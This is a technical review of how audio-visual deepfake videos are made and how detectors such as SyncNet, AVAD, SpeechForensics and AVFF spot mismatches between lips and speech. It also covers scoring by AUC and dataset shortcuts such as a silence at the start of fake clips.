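# Detecting AI-generated video by mismatches between sound and picture, now that both are generated together

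## How fake talking videos are made and how detectors are scored

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording that a deep-learning system has created or altered. Deepfakes first appeared at the end of 2017, according to *Deepfake* (Altuncu, Franqueira and Li, 2024), a review of the field's definitions and measures. Many of the damaging ones show a person talking. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions company executives who seem to authorise a transfer of money and doctors who seem to give medical advice.

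In genuine footage of someone talking, the lip and jaw movements that shape the sound also appear in the picture. A single-modality detector examines only the picture or only the sound for traces left by a generating program. A mismatch detector compares the two and classifies the video as fake when they agree too little. The size of the mismatch depends on how the forger produced the sound and picture.

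### Three ways to make a talking fake

The simplest way to fake a talking video is to make or alter the sound or the picture separately and join it to the other. Khalid, Tariq and colleagues (2021) did this with cloned voices in *FakeAVCeleb*, a test set of celebrity clips. They transcribed a real clip with speech-to-text software, gave the transcript and the speaker's recorded voice to a voice-cloning program, and laid the new speech over the untouched footage. A face swap keeps the sound and puts another person's face on the speaker's head, preserving the speaker's pose and expression. *Understanding Audiovisual Deepfake Detection* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar fake, the "puppet-master", as the transfer of one person's expressions and movements onto another.

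To make a lip-synced video, a forger starts with a finished voice track and uses a program to regenerate the mouth or the whole face to fit it. The voice may be a clone, an impersonator or a genuine recording from another occasion. Wav2Lip, a widely used program, changes the mouth in existing footage, while other programs animate a still photo. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2020) discusses software that takes typed text and alters only a few words of a recording, which can be enough to reverse its meaning. In all these cases, the sound shapes the picture, not the other way around.

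Jointly generated video comes from one process that links sound and picture throughout. A user types a description or supplies a picture and receives a clip in which the speaker, the voice and the room may all be invented. Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 work this way, and both are among the commercial generators from which Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled a set of test clips in *Leave No Stone Unturned*. The survey *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) uses "joint" more broadly, applying "joint audio-visual manipulation" to a cloned voice combined with lip-sync editing, which uses separate tools and fits the picture to an existing voice track.

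### The four labels

Test sets commonly sort their clips by which track is fake. Khalid and colleagues introduced this scheme in FakeAVCeleb, and its abbreviations are common in the literature.

| Label | Sound and picture | Typical origin | Clips in FakeAVCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVRA | Real video, real audio | Untouched footage | 500 |
| RVFA | Real video, fake audio | Cloned voice over real footage | 500 |
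| FVRA | Fake video, real audio | Face swap, or lips fitted to a real recording | 9,000 |
| FVFA | Fake video, fake audio | Cloned voice with a swapped or lip-synced face; joint generation | 10,000 |

The last label, FVFA, covers both clips whose mouth movements were fitted to a cloned voice afterwards and clips whose sound and picture were generated together, although the link between the tracks arises differently in each. All 10,000 FVFA clips in FakeAVCeleb came from chains of separate tools. In *MOZAIC*, Raza, Hafez and colleagues (2026) released a much newer set of 137,745 clips, in which every source clip appears under all four labels so that a tester can measure the effect of each track directly. Its fakes come from three video programs and one voice converter, none of which generates sound and picture together. A high score on FVFA clips from either set is therefore not direct evidence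 that a detector can catch jointly generated clips.

### Why separately made tracks disagree

Phonemes are the units of speech sound that distinguish one word from another. A viseme is the visible mouth shape that goes with a phoneme. A speaker has to close the lips completely to say the M in "mother", the B in "brother" or the P in "parent". For the CH in "chair", the teeth come close together and the lips move forward. Several phonemes can share one viseme, and the set of visemes is small. *The Lipreading Gap* (2026), a comparison of lipreading software with human lipreaders, uses a Microsoft scheme with 22 viseme classes, including one for silence.

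M, B and P share a mouth shape, so closed lips fit "mama", "baba" and "papa" equally well and cannot confirm which word the person said. A mismatch is stronger evidence than a match, because lips that stay open fit none of the three. Agarwal and colleagues checked 1,582 occurrences of M, B and P in genuine videos and found the lips closed in 99.7% of them. They attributed the few exceptions to transcription or labelling errors.

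When a cloned voice is laid over real footage, the sound may not match the lips. For example, the speaker's lips might close for a B one second into the clip, while the clone, reading the same sentence a little more slowly, reaches that B at 1.2 seconds. At 25 frames a second, the sound is five frames late, and the mouth may already have opened for the vowel. The gap will be different at the next word. Khalid and colleagues considered it impossible to generate the fake speech with the timing of the original, so they described these clips as not lip-synced. Ordinary editing or file conversion can also put sound and picture out of sync, but shifting the whole soundtrack easily fixes a constant delay, and no single shift can fix a gap that keeps changing.

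Synthetic speech can be wrong in its sounds as well as its timing. Zhou and Lim (2021), in *Joint Audio-Visual Deepfake Detection*, describe a text-to-speech program that pronounced "moment" more like "wow-mount", which did not match the lip movements of the person who had said "moment".

Face swaps are a harder case, and the sources describe them differently. Khalid and colleagues treat a swapped clip as perfectly in sync because the forger left the sound alone. Zhou and Lim show frames from face-swapped videos in which the lips do not match the words. Both descriptions can be true of the same clip, because a swap keeps the timing of the original mouth movements but redraws the lips, and can get their shape wrong at particular moments.

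Voice conversion leaves even less mismatch to find. Instead of reading out a text, a converter takes real speech and changes who seems to be speaking. The one that Raza and colleagues used preserves the words and timing, so the lips in the original footage still fit, and the remaining conflict is between the voice and the person on screen. They tested 12 general-purpose AI models that accept both sound and video on clips from their set. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly labelled 43.6% of the fakes in which only the picture was false and 7.5% of those in which only the voice was. These models had no training for the task, so the figures are a poor guide to specialised detectors, but they suggest that a changed voice is easy to miss when the lips still match.

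So "agreement" between sound and picture is really several things, and a fake can fail on one while passing on the others.

| Kind of agreement | What a detector compares | Example of a disagreement | Fakes likely to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the mouth moves and when the sound comes | The lips close a fifth of a second before the B | Cloned voice over real footage |
| Mouth shape and speech sound | Viseme and phoneme | The lips stay apart during an M | Lip-synced video, face swap |
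| Voice and face or identity | The voice and the person on screen | One person's face with another's voice | Voice conversion, face swap |
| Sound and scene | The soundtrack as a whole and what the picture shows | The speaker describes one activity while the video shows another | Any fake with a carelessly chosen or invented soundtrack |

Peng and colleagues group timing and mouth shape as "micro-coherence", which a program has to check segment by segment. They treat the fit between sound and scene as "macro-coherence", a property of the whole clip. Checking whether a voice belongs to the person shown often requires something from outside the video, such as a genuine recording of that person.

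### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each clip a number. A mismatch detector computes a coherence score, which measures how well the clip's sound and picture fit each other. A low coherence score makes a clip suspicious, so it is simplest to reverse the scale and call it a suspicion score.

The usual summary of such numbers is the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. If three fakes have suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three real clips have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of one fake and one real clip. The fake scores higher in every pair except the one that matches the fake at 0.4 with the real clip at 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 89%. A tied pair counts as half. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. AUC stands for "area under the curve" because it equals the area under a graph of the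 share of fakes caught against the share of real clips wrongly flagged, as the cut-off between "real" and "fake" moves.

A mismatch detector's AUC can also fall below 50% if the fakes' sound and picture fit each other very well. If three such fakes replace the old ones and get suspicion scores of only 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, while the three real clips stay the same, the fake has the higher score in three of the nine pairs. The AUC is then 33%, and the detector tends to rank real clips as more suspicious. Altuncu and colleagues write that no classifier can have an AUC below 50%, since one could flip its output and get a better one. That is right for someone who already knows whether the detector ranks fakes above or below real clips. But flipping this detector would raise its AUC to 67% on the new fakes and lower it to 11% on the old ones, and a user with an unknown clip cannot tell which kind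 of fake it might be.

Acting on a score requires choosing a threshold. In the first example, a threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three fakes and flags one real clip. Accuracy, the share of all clips classified correctly, is then four out of six. The false-alarm rate, the share of real clips wrongly flagged, is one in three. The share of fakes missed is also one in three, and the error rate at the point where these two are equal is called the equal error rate. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm but still misses one fake, while lowering it to 0.35 catches all three fakes but keeps the false alarm. Accuracy is five out of six either way, so it doesn't show which kind of error the detector makes.

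Accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of clips. FakeAVCeleb has 500 fully real videos and 19,500 with something fake in them, so a program that always answered "fake" would be 97.5% accurate but have an AUC of 50%. Zhou and Lim tested on equal numbers of all four combinations of real and fake audio and video, which represents each kind of fake more fairly. But three-quarters of those clips still contain some forgery, so always answering "fake" would be 75% accurate.

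Outside the laboratory the imbalance is usually reversed, with real clips outnumbering fakes, and false alarms become the main problem. *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* gives an example where one clip in a thousand is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real clips. Out of 100,000 clips, the detector catches 90 of the 100 fakes but also flags 999 of the 99,900 real clips, so only about 8.3% of the flagged clips are fake. The AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not change with the proportion of fakes.

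These numbers predict a detector's later performance only if the test fakes resemble the ones it will be used on, and often they do not. The standard check on whether a detector has learned anything general is to test it on an unseen generator, a program whose output was not in its training data. Raza and colleagues trained detectors on their set, and the best chose the correct label out of four for 98.4% of clips. When they retrained without any clips from the face-swap program and tested on that program's fakes together with the real clips, accuracy fell to 78.3%. The drop is even larger on video from the open internet. The same survey reports that the AUC of open-source video detectors was on average 50% lower on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of about 44 hours of video from 88 web sources, than on their original benchmarks, though compression and unfamiliar footage probably contributed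 along with new generators. Gazis and colleagues regard performance across generators as the field's central open problem.

Much of the appeal of mismatch detection is that it should work whichever programs the forger used. Traces in the pixels tend to be specific to one program and change with the next version, whereas lips and speech disagree because the forger produced the two tracks separately. Zhou and Lim found that adding a comparison of the tracks helped their detector with unfamiliar types of fake. Joint generation makes both tracks in one process, and *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* expects mismatch cues to weaken when the tracks are "synchronized by construction". That expectation still has to be tested. A generator may link sound and picture imperfectly and leave errors for a detector to find. It may also link them about as well as real life does, which would push the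 AUC towards 50%, or more closely than real life does, which would push it below 50%.

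## How detectors measure whether lips match speech

A soundtrack is a series of air-pressure readings and a video is a series of images, so a mismatch detector has to convert both into the same form before it can compute a coherence score. Most detectors convert them into lists of numbers, but mouth shapes and written words also work and are easier for a person to check. The choice of form largely determines which mismatches a detector can catch, and it affects whether the developer needs a collection of fakes for training.

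### Sliding the sound along the picture

*Out of time* (Chung and Zisserman, 2016) introduced SyncNet, now the most popular program for the numerical comparison, to help fix a problem in television. Sound and picture can be several hundred milliseconds apart by the time they reach the viewer, and the average viewer notices when the sound is more than about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late. SyncNet measures the gap from the sound and picture alone.

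SyncNet consists of two neural networks. One takes five consecutive images of the mouth, which last 0.2 seconds at 25 frames a second. The other takes 0.2 seconds of sound, represented as a grid of numbers giving its strength in 13 frequency bands at 20 successive moments. Each network turns its input into a list of 256 numbers called an embedding. Both embeddings are points in the same space, and training aims to put each sound close to the mouth movements that go with it.

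Chung and Zisserman trained the networks on about 600 hours of BBC news footage. A genuine pair was a stretch of mouth images with its own sound. For a false pair, they kept the images and took sound from up to two seconds away in the same clip. If they had used another clip, the networks could have told the pairs apart by the speaker instead of the timing. Training minimises this error:

$$E=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[y_n d_n^2+(1-y_n)\max(m-d_n,\,0)^2\right],\qquad d_n=\lVert v_n-a_n\rVert$$

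Here $v_n$ and $a_n$ are the picture and sound embeddings of pair $n$, $d_n$ is the distance between them, and $y_n$ is 1 for a genuine pair and 0 for a false one. A genuine pair adds to the error whenever its embeddings are apart, and a false pair adds to it only when its embeddings are closer than a fixed margin $m$. Training requires no hand labeling and no fakes.

To measure the delay in a video, SyncNet takes one window of mouth images and computes its distance to every sound window within a second on either side. It does the same for other mouth windows and averages the distances for each delay. The delay with the smallest average distance is the offset. The confidence score is the gap between that smallest distance and the median distance over all delays. When the sound belongs to the lips, one delay fits much better than the rest. Chung and Zisserman plotted two such examples, one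 in sync and one with early sound, and the confidence was around 6 or 7 in both. In a dubbed video, all delays fit about equally badly and the confidence is close to zero. For 81% of single 0.2-second windows, the error in the offset was too small for a viewer to notice. Many windows contain no speech, so averaging over a whole clip raised the figure above 99%.

A similarity matrix is a convenient way to picture the comparison. Each row stands for a moment in the picture, each column for a moment in the sound, and each cell contains a number for how well the two fit. In a real, well-synchronised video, the mouth at each moment fits the sound at the same moment and few others. If high values are bright, the matrix shows a bright diagonal line from the top left to the bottom right on a dark background. A constant delay moves the line sideways without breaking it. In this small example with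 invented values, the sound is one step late:

| | Sound 1 | Sound 2 | Sound 3 | Sound 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mouth 1** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **Mouth 2** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Mouth 3** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Mouth 4** | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The main diagonal averages 0.1, while the diagonal one step to the right averages 0.8, so the offset is one step. If a cloned voice were laid over real footage, the delay between them would keep changing, so the line would break into pieces at different distances from the main diagonal, and no single diagonal would have a high average. An unrelated voice produces no line. Even in a genuine video, a pause produces a bright square instead of a line, because a closed mouth matches any silent moment.

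SyncNet's confidence can serve directly as a coherence score, but developers of lip-sync programs use the same measure. *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (2020), which introduced Wav2Lip, proposes measures based on SyncNet for judging such programs. Liu, She and colleagues (2024) report in *Lips Are Lying* that Wav2Lip's training also includes a discriminator, a second network that scores the generated video. A program tuned this way will tend to do well on any detector that makes a similar comparison. Nayak, Schuler and colleagues (2022) note in *A Deep Dive Into Neural Synchrony Evaluation for Audio visual Translation* that SyncNet's makers meant it to correct time shifts, but many researchers use it to assess jitter, meaning local discrepancies between sound and picture.

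### Checking for closed lips

Agarwal and colleagues' method checks only the closed-lip sounds M, B and P. Speech-to-text software transcribes the soundtrack, a person corrects the transcript, and an alignment program marks when each phoneme starts and ends. For every M, B or P, the method takes six video frames around the start of the sound, because the lips should close just before it. The sound passes if the mouth is fully closed in at least one of the six frames.

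A harmless delay between sound and picture would make many genuine occurrences fail, so Agarwal and colleagues shift the whole soundtrack by up to a second in either direction, in steps of a tenth of a second, and keep the shift that gives the most passes. For four fakes they found on Instagram and YouTube, this raised the share of occurrences that passed from 45.5% to 90.9%.

An analyst can judge by eye whether the mouth is closed, but Agarwal and colleagues also tried two automatic methods. One measures brightness along a vertical line through the middle of the mouth. The brightness stays close to skin tone when the lips are closed, but an open mouth adds bright teeth and a dark cavity. The other method is a neural network, which they trained on 15,600 frames of Barack Obama after labelling his mouth in each frame as open or closed. Neither method needs fake videos for training, because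 an open or closed mouth looks the same in real and fake videos.

In tests from 2020, the lips closed when they should have 76.8% of the time in fakes that a program had fitted to a new recording. In fakes made by editing a transcript, they did so 70.2% of the time when the edits were short and 18.7% when they were long. Most of these fakes got the mouth right much of the time, so a detector has to collect failures over a whole clip. The recording-driven fakes failed about once every seven seconds. The four fakes from the internet failed about once every twenty seconds, so a ten-second clip of that quality could easily contain no failures.

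Agarwal and colleagues flagged a video as fake if its failure rate was higher than the 0.3% they had found in genuine footage. When an analyst judged the mouths in 30-second clips, this rule correctly classified 97.8% of the recording-driven fakes and 96.0% of the genuine videos. The brightness method was slightly worse, at 97.0% and 93.4%. The neural network did as well on fakes of Obama but fell to 81.0% on the short edits, which showed other people.

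The results are easy to explain to a court or a newsroom, since an analyst can point to the frame where the lips should have met. But the method ignores most of the speech in a clip, and a generator that reliably closes the lips for three sounds will pass it. Agarwal and colleagues expected forgers to adapt in this way. The method also struggles with low-quality copies, because blurring hides a small gap between the lips. After the researchers shrank videos to half size and enlarged them again, the brightness method was only 83.8% accurate at judging whether the lips were closed.

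### Comparing two transcripts

A detector can use whole sentences by turning both the sound and the picture into text. Bohacek and Farid (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, run speech-to-text software on the sound and automatic lipreading software on the silent picture, then compare the two transcripts. They tested this on videos they had created and on fakes from the internet, with clips of varying length and resolution. The mismatch was significantly larger in lip-synced videos than in authentic ones.

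*DiMoDif* (2024) illustrates the same idea with a formula for the distance between two transcripts:

$$d=\frac{\text{edits needed to turn one text into the other}}{\text{length of the first text}+\text{length of the second}}$$

The distance is 0% for identical texts and 100% for completely different ones. If the soundtrack is "the bill is paid" and the lipreading software returns "the mill is made", turning the first text into the second takes four word edits, deleting "bill" and "paid" and inserting "mill" and "made". The two texts have eight words in total, so the distance is 50%. Yet the lips match the speech, because B, P and M share a viseme.

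For this reason, a distance above zero is not by itself a sign of forgery, and a tester has to compare it with the distances that genuine videos usually produce. The lipreading software also has to work for the language and camera angle, because a genuine video looks fake when the software fails. The basic version of this method needs no fake videos for training, since it can use existing speech-to-text and lipreading programs trained on genuine speech, but DiMoDif's full detector trains on both real and fake videos. If a generator draws lips that a lipreader can read correctly, the two transcripts will agree and provide no evidence of forgery.

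### Models trained only on genuine video

A more general approach is to train a model on a large amount of genuine speech and flag whatever departs from it. Feng, Chen and Owens (2023) did this in *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection*, with a detector that later papers call AVAD. They wanted to avoid a simple test for out-of-sync video because it would also flag genuine recordings with a constant delay.

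AVAD starts with a synchronisation network similar to SyncNet. For each video frame, the network computes how well the mouth fits the sound at every delay up to 15 frames earlier or later, which makes 31 possibilities. It then turns these scores into probabilities:

$$S(i,j)=\frac{\exp\phi(V_i,A_j)}{\sum_{k=i-15}^{i+15}\exp\phi(V_i,A_k)}$$

In this formula, $\phi(V_i,A_j)$ is the network's raw score for picture $i$ with sound $j$, and $S(i,j)$ is the probability that the two belong together. Each frame therefore has its own row of 31 probabilities, which add up to one. These rows are a strip of the similarity matrix on either side of the diagonal. A second network, trained on other genuine clips, predicts each row from the rows before it. Multiplying the predictions gives a probability for the whole sequence:

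$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=0}^{N-1}p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

Each $x_i$ is a row, and $N$ is 50 frames, or two seconds. The likelihood is autoregressive, meaning each step depends on the steps before it. AVAD flags the videos with the lowest probability.

A simplified case shows why a constant delay adds little to the suspicion score. Suppose each row contains only the most likely delay, and that after several frames with a delay of three, the model gives a 90% chance to another three and a 1% chance to a jump to minus four. The score is the sum of the negative logarithms of these chances, so another three adds only 0.11, while the jump adds 4.6, more than 40 times as much. Feng and colleagues compared AVAD with a simpler version that treats every frame separately and so mainly penalises large delays. Averaged over all the types of fake in their test, the simpler version had an AUC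 of 85.1% and AVAD had 90.0%.

In their main 2023 test of AVAD, Feng and colleagues used 100 real and 500 fake clips from FakeAVCeleb. AVAD's AUC was between 93.7% and 95.8% on the four types of fake with an altered picture. It was only 71.6% on cloned voices over real footage, which is surprising because the timing should drift most in those clips. On KoDF, a large Korean-language set, the AUC was 86.9%. However, all four altered-picture types had gone through Wav2Lip, and the KoDF fakes were also lip-synced, so these results are weak evidence of how well AVAD detects face swaps. Feng and colleagues warn that AVAD is poorly suited to fakes that change a speaker's appearance without much changing how the mouth moves.

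*SpeechForensics* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses AV-HuBERT, a model that represents what someone is saying as well as when the mouth moves. The model was trained only on genuine talking videos, 433 hours from one collection and 1,326 hours from another. Training hides parts of the sound and mouth images, and the model predicts which of a fixed set of speech categories belongs in each gap. It has to use the surrounding speech to fill a long gap, so its embeddings reflect context as well as individual sounds. Training also sometimes leaves out either the sound or the images entirely, so that the finished model can process either one alone.

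SpeechForensics runs the model once on the lips and once on the sound, and gets an embedding from each for every frame. Its coherence score is the average cosine similarity between them:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(e^v_t,e^a_t),\qquad \cos(u,w)=\frac{u\cdot w}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. To allow for a constant delay, Liang and colleagues shift one track against the other, average the similarity at each shift, and keep the highest average. Each shift corresponds to a diagonal of the similarity matrix near the main one. A threshold of about 0.3 separated almost every type of fake from real video.

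The paper also tests dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes one track to fit the other, so that the path through the matrix can bend. This could help with genuine videos whose delay varies. But on FaceForensics++, a set of face swaps and altered facial expressions, it lowered the AUC from 97.6% to 93.7%. The paper attributes this to delays being more irregular in fakes than in real videos, so warping improves the alignment of fakes more.

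To test how much the wider context matters, Liang and colleagues built a cut-down version of the detector that compares five video frames with 0.2 seconds of sound, as SyncNet does. They ran this version, the full detector and AVAD on FakeAVCeleb. The AUCs for each type of fake were as follows.

| How the forger made the picture | Short-window version | AVAD | SpeechForensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap (Faceswap) | 69.3% | 52.8% | 93.9% |
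| Face swap (FSGAN) | 85.4% | 53.9% | 96.0% |
| Wav2Lip | 0.1% | 93.9% | 100% |
| Faceswap and Wav2Lip | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| FSGAN and Wav2Lip | 0.1% | 94.3% | 99.9% |

The short-window version gave almost every Wav2Lip fake a better coherence score than almost every real clip. AVAD's synchronisation network also works on five frames and 0.2 seconds of sound, yet AVAD caught most of the same fakes. It scores whether the pattern of delays looks like genuine speech, and that pattern can be unusual even when the lips and sound match very well. On plain face swaps, AVAD performed close to chance, consistent with its developers' warning.

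Liang and colleagues attribute the full version's success to long-range consistency, which Wav2Lip does not reproduce. Consistent with this, the detector's performance on FaceForensics++ kept improving as they lengthened the clips from one second to 16. Its AUC was 99.0% on FakeAVCeleb, excluding clips in which only the voice was fake, and 91.7% on KoDF. Compression, blurring and other damage lowered its AUC on FaceForensics++ only from 97.6% to an average of 94.1%. The detector should do worse on clips with long silences or loud background music, and it cannot catch forgeries that leave the mouth region unchanged.

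Long-range consistency may not remain a weakness of fakes. Wav2Lip fits lips to a finished voice track, but there is no obvious reason why a generator that models whole sentences of speech and movement together would have the same weakness.

### Detectors trained on labelled fakes

The remaining group of detectors learns from clips that carry the label "real" or "fake". The simplest way to do this is to keep the comparison between the tracks and let a classifier decide which differences matter. AV-Lip-Sync+, from Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues (2023), in *AV-Lip-Sync+*, also uses AV-HuBERT to get a lip embedding $F_{v,i}$ and a sound embedding $F_{a,i}$ for each frame $i$. It then computes the absolute difference, number by number:

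$$F_{\text{sync}}=\{\,|F_{v,i}-F_{a,i}|\,\}_{i=1}^{T}$$

This method gives a long list of differences for every frame, whereas averaging cosines gives one number per clip. A network that spans several time scales takes these lists and a combined embedding of both tracks, and outputs the probability that the clip is fake. An earlier detector by the same group used Wav2Lip to generate the lip movements that should accompany the soundtrack, then compared them with those in the video.

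Shahzad and colleagues recognised that a lip comparison can miss a face swap that barely changes the mouth, so they made a second version of their detector that also examines the whole face. Examining the whole face can reveal traces at the edge of a swapped face, but it relies on the picture alone, as a single-modality detector does.

*AVFF* (Oorloff, Koppisetti and colleagues, 2024) relies more on an initial stage of training that uses only real talking faces, taken from the public LRS3 collection. The model divides a 3.2-second clip into eight time slices and computes embeddings for the sound and the picture in each. It then hides the sound in four slices and the picture in the other four. One network predicts the missing picture embeddings from the sound, and another predicts the missing sound embeddings from the picture. The model reconstructs the hidden parts of the clip from the original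 and predicted embeddings, which it can do well only if it has learned how speech and faces go together. Training also pulls matching sound and picture embeddings together, as SyncNet's does.

In the second stage, a classifier takes each track's original embeddings and the embeddings predicted from the other track. Oorloff and colleagues trained it on labelled clips from FakeAVCeleb and reported an AUC of 99.1% on the 30% of clips they had held back. When they trained the first stage with only the SyncNet-like objective, leaving out the reconstruction task, the AUC was 90.3%. The first stage, trained only on real clips, already separated real from fake clips to some extent.

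AVFF's advantage was clearest on the fakes that AVAD detected least well. When Oorloff and colleagues tested AVFF on cloned voices over real footage, a type of fake they had left out of its training data, its AUC was 92.4%, compared with AVAD's 71.6%. Its AUC was 95.5% on KoDF and 86.2% on a subset of a third collection, DFDC. AVFF needs both sound and picture, and it has trouble with several speakers, hands or masks over the mouth, and genuine videos whose sound lags. It also uses only five video frames a second, so it can miss a brief closing of the lips. It probably doesn't measure the fine timing that the M, B and P check relies on.

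A supervised detector can score well without relying on mismatch between lips and speech. *Exposing Lip-syncing Deepfakes from Mouth Inconsistencies* (Datta, Jia and Lyu, 2024) describes a detector that ignores the sound and compares open-mouth frames with one another, looking for changes in the shape of the mouth and the look of the teeth and tongue. After training on Wav2Lip fakes from FakeAVCeleb, it reached an AUC of 97% on other such fakes and 91% on lip-synced videos from KoDF. Fakes from that period clearly had faults detectable from the picture alone, and a detector given both tracks could have learned to use those faults instead of comparing sound with picture.

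A detector trained on labelled fakes can also be less accurate on fakes made by other programs. Liu and colleagues trained their detector on Wav2Lip fakes, and it correctly classified 95.3% of clips in a test with Wav2Lip. Accuracy fell to 79.3% on TalkLip, a lip-sync program absent from the training data. *DF-MoE* (2026), which combines several existing detectors, reuses AVFF but drops its second stage to prevent overfitting, the tendency of a model to learn peculiarities of its training data. It also freezes the networks that link sound and picture, because training them further could cause overfitting too.

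One compromise is to make the fakes from genuine footage. Wei (2026), in *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-visual Pseudo-fakes*, introduces small errors into real clips and trains a classifier to tell the altered clips from the originals. One kind of error shifts the face by two frames, or the sound by 20 to 50 milliseconds, within a short part of the clip and blends the result into the original. Another replaces a single frame and its sound with a similar moment from elsewhere in the same video, which keeps the two tracks matched but creates a slight jump within each. The classifier is therefore trained on some forgeries in which sound and picture still match, which no detector that measures only whether they match can catch.

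Wei compared this approach with AVH-Align, a detector trained only on genuine video. The test set, TalkingHeadBench, includes talking faces from diffusion models, the type of generator behind many recent video programs. The classifier trained on damaged clips had an AUC of 77.8%. AVH-Align had an AUC of 28.5%, which means it tended to rate fakes as better matched than genuine videos.

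## What the high scores on older test sets measured

AVFF's AUC of 99.1% on FakeAVCeleb is not by itself strong evidence for comparing sound with picture. A fake clip can differ from a real one in many other ways, and a detector trained on labelled clips will use whichever difference separates them most easily. Researchers call an accidental feature of a test set a shortcut if it separates real from fake without being evidence of forgery. FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, two of the most widely used sets of fakes with sound, have a shortcut in common.

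### How the two sets were made

Khalid and colleagues took the 500 real clips in FakeAVCeleb from VoxCeleb2, a large collection of YouTube videos of celebrities. Each clip shows a different person, alone and facing the camera, speaking English for 7.8 seconds on average. For the face swaps, they paired people of the same gender and ethnic group, using a face-recognition service to find the five most similar faces. Faceswap and FSGAN swapped the faces, SV2TTS cloned the voices, and Wav2Lip fitted the lips to the speech. The researchers then inspected a sample of the results, and good lip-sync was one of their criteria for keeping a fake.

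AV-Deepfake1M is larger and its forgeries are shorter. According to *Investigating self-supervised representations for audio-visual deepfake detection* (Boldisor, Smeu and colleagues, 2025), it has more than a million videos of about 2,000 people. ChatGPT changed part of each transcript, a speech program (VITS or YourTTS) generated the new words, and TalkLip redrew the mouth to match them. The rest of the clip is genuine, so any mismatch lasts only a moment.

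### A silence at the start of the fakes

*Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* (Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues, 2024) found that the fakes in both sets begin with a very brief silence that the real clips lack. This silence alone separates real from fake almost perfectly, but it is unrelated to lip movement and a forger could easily remove it.

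One test is to trim the silence from the test clips and score the detectors again. Wei compiled results for five detectors with and without trimming. MRDF-CE and the supervised version of AVH-Align were trained on real and fake clips from the same dataset they were tested on, while the other three were trained only on real video.

| Detector | FakeAVCeleb, untrimmed | FakeAVCeleb, trimmed | AV-Deepfake1M, untrimmed | AV-Deepfake1M, trimmed |
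|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRDF-CE | 98.2% | 86.2% | 97.8% | 50.1% |
| AVH-Align, supervised | 99.2% | 99.2% | 100% | 83.1% |
| AVH-Align | – | 94.6% | – | 83.5% |
| SpeechForensics | – | 98.8% | – | 68.2% |
| AVAD | – | 84.7% | – | 54.3% |

On AV-Deepfake1M, MRDF-CE's AUC fell from almost perfect to chance level when the silence was trimmed. Something other than the trimming may have caused part of that drop, because the untrimmed figures are published ones, while Wei retrained the detector for the trimmed test. The supervised version of AVH-Align lost 17 points on AV-Deepfake1M but none on FakeAVCeleb, so silence was not the only sign that FakeAVCeleb's fakes were fake.

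Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025), in *DeepFake Doctor*, found the silence in every type of FakeAVCeleb fake with a cloned voice. They counted a silence if the sound stayed below a 20-decibel threshold for at least 20 milliseconds. To measure its effect, they built SIMBA, a simple detector that processes sound and picture in separate networks and joins their outputs at the end. They tested SIMBA on a type of fake left out of its training, before and after trimming.

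The largest drop was on cloned voices over real footage, where the lips and speech should match least. One version of SIMBA had an AUC of 99.98% on these clips before trimming and 53.7% afterwards, so it had learned almost nothing about them except the silence. Klemt and colleagues then started each training example at a random point in the clip, which usually skips the silence. After this change, trimming made little difference. The best version trained this way had an AUC of 98.5% on trimmed clips, so these fakes do contain other evidence. SIMBA could be finding it in the cloned voice alone, since its design doesn't force it to compare the sound with the picture.

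Klemt and colleagues also found that the usual way of testing on "unseen" fakes in FakeAVCeleb leaks information. Testers count Wav2Lip with real sound and Wav2Lip with a cloned voice as two types, so holding out one still leaves Wav2Lip's traces in the training data. The set has only one voice-cloning program, so a held-out type with a cloned voice is never entirely new. On cloned voices over real footage, AVFF had an AUC of 92.4%, 21 points higher than AVAD's. Some of that lead may come from AVFF's training on other fakes with the same cloning program and the same opening silence, whereas AVAD trained on no fakes.

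The usual procedure also left out plain face swaps with their original sound. When Klemt and colleagues held out every clip made with Faceswap, SIMBA's versions had AUCs between 77% and 88%. The one Faceswap type in the usual procedure also had a cloned voice, and SIMBA had reached 100% on it.

### How little a detector needs

Boldisor and colleagues tested how much of a detector's score depends on the detector at all. They took networks that other researchers had trained for general purposes, such as recognising speech or matching images to captions, and left them unchanged. On top they put a linear probe, the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each number in a frame's embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. A clip's suspicion score is

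$$s(x)=\log\sum_t \exp\left(w\cdot\phi(x)_t\right)$$

where $\phi(x)_t$ is the embedding of frame $t$ and $w$ is the list of weights. The sum of exponentials behaves much like a maximum, so a few suspicious frames are enough to raise the score of a whole clip. Because the probe is so simple, a high AUC means that the embeddings already contained whatever separates real from fake.

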